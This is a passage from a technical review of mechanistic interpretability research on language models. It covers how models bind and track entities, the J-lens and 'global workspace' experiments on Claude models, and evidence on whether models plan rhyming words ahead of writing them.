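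Model size explains only part of the range in capacity. Five Pythia models had capacities of 3 to 6 pairs, even though the largest has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest, while Qwen2.5-3B reached 24. A finer measurement of 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters suggested that capacity grows roughly as the 0.82 power of size, so doubling the parameters would multiply it by about 1.8. All the models are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about today's largest models.

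A model can give a wrong answer even when its activations still contain the right pair. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained linear probes to read the right answer from models' activations. With eight pairs, the probes were right on 32 per cent of the questions the models got wrong, against 12.5 per cent for guessing among the words in the list. The researchers then steered the model towards the probe's answer whenever the two disagreed. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, although it also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

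Distance can have a similar effect even with only two pairs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) separated the pairs from the question with filler. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word at a distance of 256 tokens, a probe recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent by chance. At 1,024 tokens, the model answered none of 400 questions correctly, but repeating the correct pair closer to the question raised this to 399. The repetition reveals the answer, so it tests whether distance causes the errors but is not a general remedy.

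A model may also use information that a probe can read for a different purpose than expected. Bogdan and Lindsey found that when Alice comes just before Bob in a list of characters, the tokens describing Bob also encode Alice's traits, along directions largely separate from those for Bob's own traits. Qwen3-32B uses this second copy of Alice's traits to work out who came after Alice or whether neighbouring characters have opposite traits. Changing the copy to make Alice tall had almost no effect on whether the model said that anyone in the list was tall. To answer that question, the model used the tokens describing Alice herself.

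### When the pairs change

A text may also move things around. CodeLlama-13B seems to handle this by gathering the relevant facts only once a question specifies a box, rather than by updating an internal picture of the world after every sentence. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such a picture in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using stories about objects in seven boxes. At the end of a story, probes for which box held each mentioned object were less than 30 per cent accurate (chance was about 12 per cent). Probes for whether an object was in the box that the question asked about were nearly 90 per cent accurate (chance was about 50 per cent).

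Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found the same for swaps. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text then swaps their contents. When asked about Box R, the models they studied replace its label with that of Box S and retrieve "sock" from where it first appeared, rather than rewriting the original pairs. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89 per cent of such questions, compared with 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads.

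Removal works less well. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks the removed object itself, without tying the mark to a box. This is harmless if each object appears only once, but should cause errors otherwise. For example, if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove it from Box 0, Box 3 should still contain the hat. CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84 per cent of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 49 per cent. Erasing the mark brought the hat back in 66 per cent of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 59 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's. When the text removed an object and then put it in another box, CodeLlama-13B still omitted it in 62 per cent of cases, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 1 per cent.

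Models can also mistake one thing for another when they act for users. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that chose the right tool every time but sometimes applied it to the wrong target, for instance by emailing the wrong Alex. Some requests were ambiguous, however, such as one to delete an old launch plan when there were several. In those cases the agent should have asked which one the user meant, and better binding would not have helped.

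## Passing one concept to many different operations

Once a model identifies France as the subject of a text, it may need the capital, the language or the continent, depending on the question. It could keep a separate representation of France for each kind of question, or a single one that many later computations can use. A single representation would let the model use the concept in tasks unrelated to how it identified France.

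In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such shared representations in Claude models. They started with concepts that a model could put into words if the occasion arose, then tested what else the model did with them.

### Finding the directions that lead to words

If a researcher adds a tiny amount to one entry of an activation and lets the model continue, every entry of the final activation shifts slightly, at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities. To build the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts:

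J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over every position t, every position t′ at or after it, and every prompt. Multiplying an activation at layer ℓ by J_ℓ estimates its contribution to the final activation, and the unembedding matrix W_U converts that into scores for all tokens:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token.

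The Jacobian for a single prompt combines a direction's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose a "France" direction raises the score of "yes" by 3 when the question is whether a country is in Europe and lowers it by 3 when the question is whether the country is in Asia. In both cases it raises the score of "France" by 1. Averaging over the two prompts cancels the effects on "yes" and keeps the effect on "France".

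An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation, which is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. It therefore assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth, which is reasonable in late layers but not in earlier ones. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only meaningless fragments until more than halfway through the model. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, showed "red" from about a third of the way through and so did not show the step through Mars. The J-lens is the worst of these methods at predicting the next word, but swaps along its directions change the model's answers most often.

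Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains part of the advantage in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" and other facts before it is clear which of them will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come later, so a method that counts effects on later words is more likely to find it.

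### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any activation, and in many different ways. To get a meaningful list, the researchers allow only a few vectors at a time and no negative amounts:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where every cᵢ ≥ 0 and at most k of them are above zero

The J-space is the set of all points that such sums can reach, usually with k no higher than 25. An activation's J-space component is the closest point in this set, and the remainder is what is left over. This decomposition resembles an SAE's, except that the dictionary comes from the Jacobian and every entry already has a label.

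In the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few it shows the word the model is about to write. From about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, it often shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-space exists before a model is trained to act as an assistant, though that training changes what appears in it.

### From spider to ant

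Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" at every position, the answer changed to "6".

They repeated this with 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate concept, each time swapping in a random concept from the same category. The answer that fitted the new concept ranked first 54 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Such swaps also work across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens showed the English word. Swapping the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long".

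In successful trials, swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8". This suggests that later steps use "spider" to produce the answer. If swapping "spider" changed the answer directly, because its vector overlaps with the vector for "8", then swapping "8" for "6" should work at the same depth.

Nanda considers a related possibility, that "Paris" is roughly the sum of a general "Frenchness" direction and a "capital city" direction. The model would then only need to add the two, much as "Austin" could become the top answer in the Dallas circuit without any neuron that requires both inputs. He thinks the difference in depth counts against this. But on some of the prompts he tried with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate, so addition may still explain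 those cases.

### One country, many questions

To test whether different operations read the same vector, the researchers swapped the "France" vector for the "China" vector in the model's activations on several prompts. The model then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, the same swap also changes the currency to the yuan. Anthropic argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. The result rules out copies along different directions, but the model could still store several copies along the same direction, because the researchers made the swap at every position and across a band of layers.

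The full test used four categories, with four concepts and four questions in each. That made 192 swaps, of which 76 produced the right new answer:

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

Swapping at double strength raised the total to 101. When a swap failed, the model usually gave its original answer, with the new one further down the ranking. Many of the failed swaps may therefore have been too weak.

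Swaps worked best when the original concept's J-lens vector was already strongly present in the activation. These vectors were most strongly present for countries and least for number words. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them within the J-space along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for the number words. The second explanation would fit the evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix, because a swap between two directions would not preserve that structure.

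### A sum in three steps

Larger numbers that the model computes along the way can behave differently. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. With the model's depth scaled to 100 layers, the lens ranks 21 first at about layer 71, 42 at about layer 79, and 49 only at the end. To test this order, the researchers added a vector that changes one of these values, at one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 around layer 79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers.

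On Sonnet 4.5, they swapped the same number into different steps of this sum:

| Swap | Calculation that remains | New top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

This is better evidence than swapping a single fact, because the same number leads to different answers depending on the next operation. A general association between 63 and one answer could not produce both 133 and 70. The last row shows that the model also represents an operation as a concept that researchers can swap. However, swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

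### How much the remainder contributes

A J-lens vector is only one way to represent a concept. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues also computed a direction for that concept without the lens, using a difference in means from other prompts that imply it. They then split this direction into its J-space component, which typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder.

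| What they swapped | New answer came top |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held fixed | 6% |

The last row is a control. Changing the remainder could make a later layer write the new concept into the J-space, which would then change the answer. To prevent this, the researchers clamped the relevant J-space amounts to their values from the original run. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared, so the remainder had affected the answer mainly through the J-space.

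In a similar test, the model had to think of an item from a category and name it. Swaps along the J-space component brought the new item into the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder and none with clamping. Swaps along the J-lens vectors themselves did so in 88 per cent, so the split loses some of the effect even when the concept has a single-word name.

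How the model's components are connected may help explain why such a small part of the activation matters so much. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer responds up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions, while it responds to the vectors that individual neurons write about as strongly as to random ones. Some attention heads also specialise in copying J-lens vectors to later positions. Removing the top 1 per cent of these heads replaced about a third of the lens's top 25 words at the most affected layers, but changed the model's predicted next token at only 5 per cent of positions.

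In their invited commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out a weakness of this evidence. The J-lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so we should expect them to have large effects inside the model too. The commentators accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, but are not yet convinced that these form one connected system. Representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing, for example, could influence the output through separate mechanisms. The France swap shows that several operations can use the same concept, which is compatible with either one connected system or several separate ones.

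### Operations that bypass the J-space

Some operations don't read a concept from the J-space even when it is there. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the question. The model then answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so finding a concept in the J-space does not establish that the model is using it.

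Other information enters the J-space only when a task calls for it. For example, a model keeps a character count when it continues text with lines of a fixed width, but the lens shows no numbers during that task. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and it answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65. When the model had to give only the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The swap did not affect where the model broke lines.

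The same concept can also serve different operations at different depths. The researchers wrote sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Ablating "France" early in the middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the task was to name a country that the sentence was not about, the same ablation made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often. Ablating it late in the middle layers made "France" less likely in both tasks.

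### How much fits at once

To measure capacity, the researchers added J-lens vectors to the reconstruction of an activation until another vector improved it no more than a random direction would, typically at about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors explained at most 10 per cent of the activation's variance beyond what random directions could.

The 25 vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After reading only "shark" in a list, the model already had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. In lists of 80 unrelated words, the lens's top 25 at any given comma included only about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model had not read yet. The J-space therefore seems to hold the category,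 with its members as a by-product. When the list changed category, the old words disappeared from the J-space within a few words, though attention can still retrieve them from earlier positions.

Some pairs of tasks compete for space more than others. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on both citrus fruits and farm animals. At tokens where one topic appeared in the lens, the other was present 46 per cent of the time, close to the 53 per cent expected if the two were independent. When the model had to concentrate on a topic and work out a sum, the figure was 9 per cent, against an expected 29 per cent. The answer to the sum also reached the lens's top five less often, in 72 per cent of trials instead of 95 per cent.

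### A blend of two countries

An operation that looks up a capital needs one country as its input. To see what happens when the input is ambiguous, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding in an ordinary sentence with a mixture of two:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They then measured how far the activation at each layer had moved from country B to country A:

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

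Here h_A and h_B are the activations for the unmixed countries, so the share is 0 for B and 1 for A. Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the share in early layers roughly followed the mixture, so an α of 0.4 would give a share of around 0.4. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, the share was usually close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. At the most ambiguous mixture, the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

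The J-space component and the remainder both eventually became all-or-nothing, the J-space component somewhat earlier. Later operations should therefore usually receive a single country, which would help the model give consistent answers about that country's capital and currency. This benefit is an inference, because the experiment measured only activations.

### Writing without the J-space

For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a range of middle layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the word it was about to write. Removing vectors over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step from almost perfect to near zero. The model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

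Results on 14 tasks divided in a similar way. Sonnet 4.5 kept roughly its normal scores on multiple-choice exams, finding the odd one out, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and extracting answers from a passage. On analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and trivia questions, it scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic describes the lost abilities as higher-order thinking and says that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space. The trivia result fits this poorly, since many trivia questions need only one fact. In the tasks the model could still do, the answer is either in the prompt or one of a few fixed labels, whereas the other tasks require the model to produce something new. The ablation may therefore impair producing an answer as well as reasoning towards it.

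Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, probably because the written steps store some intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold. If the model has written "4 + 17 = 21", later tokens can get the 21 from the text, so the model no longer has to carry it silently through the layers. But each written step may still need some silent computation.

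In ordinary prose, the model no longer predicted the next word using facts it would normally infer from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech or the nationality of a botanist. It produced a plausible generic continuation instead. A fluency score would miss most of this damage, because such text can be fluent and still be wrong for its context.

When the models wrote at length about their own experience, Gurnee and colleagues restricted the ablation to the first third of the middle layers, because removing more vectors or ablating in later layers tended to make the responses incoherent. In Haiku 4.5, coherence declined before the ablation had any other noticeable effect.

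### Missing concepts and missing structure

The J-lens has a vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it has no single vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens. In a scenario about blackmail, it can show only "black". To partly fix this, the researchers built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each word and used the average activation at the end, corrected for what all the words have in common. Swapping the template-lens vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names could not do this. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, like the tuned lens, and researchers have to choose its words in advance.

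Some swaps probably failed because the lens has no names for the concepts involved. The lens can also list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate to one another, which leaves the binding problem unsolved. The researchers also cannot interpret some readouts and do not know whether they are noise or concepts without a one-word name.

### The comparison with the brain

The study takes its name from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcome the comparison but also list differences in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back and sustain themselves, while a language model passes information forward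 through its layers and can loop only by writing tokens and reading them again. The theory also predicts that the brain has neurons dedicated to the workspace, whereas J-lens vectors share units with everything else.

Dehaene and Naccache first objected that 25 active concepts was far more than the three or four people can hold in working memory, and that nobody had shown all-or-nothing entry into the J-space. The word lists and ambiguous inputs partly answer these objections, but both researchers still consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

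Butlin and colleagues add that the theory describes a workspace that connects separate modules, and that the study does not show such modules in Claude. The results of the swaps do not depend on the analogy, so none of this affects them. Whether a model with a workspace would be conscious is a separate question.

### Results on an open model

Nanda reports in his commentary that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, so the effect is not unique to Claude. He concludes from the evidence that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He is less sure about the more detailed claims about its properties, some of which may not hold in other models. He also has preliminary evidence that the Qwen model uses tokens as comments on what it reads. On ambiguous sentences, the lens showed Chinese characters meaning "what does this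 mean", and these seemed to affect how the model processed the sentence.

Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that are not there. He thinks these errors matter more for interventions than for reading. Ablating along an imperfect vector leaves part of the concept behind, and pushing harder to compensate adds more of the vector's error to the activation.

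## Planning words before they are written

To end a line of rhyming verse well, a model needs a word that fits both the rhyme and the sentence. It could write most of the line and then look for a rhyme, or it could choose the word early and write the line to lead up to it. The finished line may look the same either way, so researchers have to examine the activations to tell which method the model used.

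Hanna and Ameisen call the second strategy latent planning, which requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write it later, beyond the next token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The activation at "Texas" may already represent "Austin", and ablating that representation may stop the model from naming the city, which would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation of "Austin" also caused the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would follow whatever the capital was called.

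Decoding a future word with a probe is even weaker evidence of planning. A model that has learned to output 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan, yet a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also tested a less artificial case, in which models were given the first sentence of a children's story and wrote a second one that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, probes at the end of the prompt predicted which of four animals would appear, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. But when they replaced all the activations at that position with those from another prompt, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time in every model they tested. The models still had access to the original sentence at earlier positions, so a plan spread over several tokens might have survived. However, the stories showed little sign of planning. One described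 the new animal as "small" and "curious", which would suit a fox but also many other animals.

### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence for both conditions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected features for sound and meaning to combine at the end of the second line to produce "rabbit".

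They then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

To see whether the plan affected the words in between, they made a second graph for the word "like". The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote a transition that fit "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

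In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after a first line ending in "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme scheme, but the rest of the line still led up to "green". One line they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

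Researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned. The 70 per cent figure doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it measures how the model responds to a plan that researchers have inserted.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

Rhyming is hard for small models, so Hanna and Ameisen began with grammar. They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun.

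About 77 per cent of the examples needed "a", so a model could score fairly well by always writing "a". The researchers therefore scored the two articles separately. Every model wrote "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, but the two smallest never wrote "an". Accuracy on "an" rose with model size in the middle of the range and passed 80 per cent only at 14 billion parameters.

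Given the right article, the smaller models produced the expected noun more than 60 per cent of the time. Sometimes a model produced it even after the wrong article, as in "a accountant". Similar errors, such as "there are 1 dog", came mostly from models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

The researchers then looked for planning features, defined as features that were active just before the article and represented the coming noun. They set these features to zero where a model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely and amplifying them made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect in cases that needed "a", probably because the models write "a" by default. Amplifying random active features did not help.

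A simpler mechanism could produce the same effects. If the "accountant" direction overlaps with the output direction for "an", it raises the score of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again while holding all other features at their original values, which blocks indirect effects. Ablation then did less damage, and amplification lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Much of the original effect therefore passes through later features, such as one for "say an".

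Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog", where this explanation is much less plausible.

The mid-sized models have far fewer planning features active on the "an" examples they get wrong than on those they get right, which suggests that they fail because the plan is missing. The ability also varies by language. In Spanish, no model wrote "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that needed it, and few planning features were active. Results were better for Chinese measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing one sentence's planning features with another's changed the measure word as expected in up to 52 per cent of cases, though the test had only ten sentences.

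### Rhymes without preparation

In all these tasks the planned word is only two tokens away. To test planning over a longer range, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 rhyming couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time and matched the vowels about 80 per cent of the time.

The circuit looks more like the last-minute strategy. The model shows little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. Near the end of that line, "near end of line" features become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which carries over its rhyme sound. Amplifying these features early made most of the models rhyme more than two words too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

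To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added rhyme features from another couplet. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This meets the first condition, at least for a sound, though not for a particular word.

For the second condition, they compared the line written under steering with the original line. They removed the last word from each and had the model complete both lines while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. Steering had changed the words before the rhyme, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling did, but these changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

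In a few couplets, however, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for "say night" before it wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen steered with such features in ordinary stories, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Only about 10 per cent of that model's steered outputs were coherent and contained the target word in a context adapted to it. Hanna and Ameisen think this may be the beginning of a mechanism for planning short phrases.

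### Steering 23 open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about small models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family, without using transcoders. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they averaged the activations over 85 first lines. They multiplied the difference between two families' averages by 1.5 to get a steering vector, which they added at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

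Steering at the last word worked in every model, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

Preparation was measured by removing the last word of the second line and having the model fill in a new one without seeing the first line. Nothing in the prompt then calls for a rhyme, so if the model still tends to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", the earlier words in the line must lead to it. In all the models, the replacement word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering favoured the rhyme they were steered towards about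 as strongly as ordinary lines favoured theirs.

A shared topic could explain part of this, since a couplet about the evening tends to mention night and light. Steering reduces this problem because the first line keeps its original topic. However, a vector averaged over lines ending in "night" and "light" may represent darkness as well as the rhyme sound.

Maar and colleagues also steered models that were answering questions, for example from "an elephant" to "a whale". In all 23 models, steering increased the share of answers with the article that fits the new noun. They conclude from these results that planning is present in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

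Steering towards one particular word was much harder. Attempts to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. So the evidence from these models is mostly for planning a sound, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for particular words.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026) investigated this difference in *Where's the Plan?*, using models of up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the activation at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did much better in couplets than in ordinary text, where they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The advantage of probing at the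 line break rather than at the next position grew with model size in all three model families they tested.

They then ran a first line with a different ending and copied its activations into the original run, at either the last word or the line break. For example, they replaced the activations of a line ending in "fright" with those of one ending in "fear", and the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines with the new rhyme when they copied the activations at every layer:

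| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B makes much use of the rhyme information at the line break. Probes also detect this information there in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but those models get the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one.

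In Gemma 3 27B, copying activations at the last word stops working at around layer 30, just as copying them at the line break starts to work. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Replacing the part of their output that came from the last word produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, compared with 63 per cent for replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect. These rates are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is very large.

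This model can also use the last word of the first line to rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that the model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to only the last word or only the line break, but not when they blocked both.

### Why the results for small models differ

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) adds results from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words like "out", which would have rhymed, and injected one for "around", intervening at one token at a time. This raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46 per cent at the last token of the prompt and had no effect at the other positions. Jacopin at first treated this as a replication of the result for Claude, but a revision in July 2026 reports that steering at the line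 break has no effect in these models. The test also can't show planning in the sense of Hanna and Ameisen, because the rhyme was the next word.

The four groups set different tests:

| Study | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Use a planned word or sound to end the line, and prepare for it | Reliable for "a" and "an" at 14B; no clear preparation in couplets |
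| Maar and colleagues | Change its rhyme when steered, and write a line that favours it | Present from 1B |
| Ma and Rui | Use the rhyme information at a given position | At the line break, only in Gemma 3 27B |
| Jacopin | Change the next word when steered at one position | Works at 1B and 2B, but only just before the word |

Much of the disagreement over whether models plan rhymes comes from experiments that change the activation at the last word of the first line. In an early layer, this is a lot like changing the word in the prompt. The change will affect the rhyme whether the model selects the rhyming word at the start of the second line or only at the end, by attending back to the first line. A successful intervention at this position therefore shows that the model uses the first line's rhyme, but not when it selects the rhyming word.

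The tests for preparation differ as well. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any preference for a rhyme had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, which may have hidden a weak effect of the words in between. Their rule for finding rhyme features also misses many of them, while the difference in means used by Maar and colleagues captures whatever separates the two sets of lines. Running both tests on the same lines would show how much of the gap in results is due to measurement.

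Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model chose correctly between "a" and "an", while Maar and colleagues tested whether steering changed how often the model used each. A model could fail the first test and pass the second. Maar and colleagues also chose questions that small models could answer, and their prompts contained an example of each article. More importantly, they made their steering vector by comparing questions answered with "an" to questions answered with "a", so it may contain the article itself. They didn't block indirect effects in this task to check whether it does.

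They did run a useful check on a related prompt, which asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left when 4 out of 7 were lost. Steering towards 1 made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. When they wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering vector must have affected the number directly, not just through the verb. This is good evidence of a planned answer, but it comes from one prompt in the largest Gemma model.

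The results for small models seem most compatible with looking up the rhyme late and adjusting the last few words to suit it. Even in Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the first line throughout the second but usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. This late lookup is enough to explain "Bathed in a golden light". The rabbit couplet is different because the plan is present before the line begins and affects a word in the middle.

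### Swapping a rhyme and a choice

Researchers can also look for plans with the J-lens, which needs no transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens shows "fight", and the model then writes "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

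Both conditions seem to hold here, since the swap changed the rhyme and a word leading up to it. But the researchers made the swap at every position, including the one just before "coming". So although the lens shows "fight" at the start of the line, the swap may have worked through later positions. The changed word is also right next to the rhyme, which makes this example more like "an accountant" than the rabbit couplet.

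In another test, the model read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome, and the model chose A, while after a sad one it showed words like "switch" and the model chose B. Both options always appeared in the prompt, so the lens wasn't just repeating what the model had read. Swapping the two sets of directions reversed the choice in both cases.

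This shows that the model represents a strategy before acting on it. It isn't latent planning by the definition above, because the answer is a single character and the model writes no words leading up to it.

### From one word to many steps

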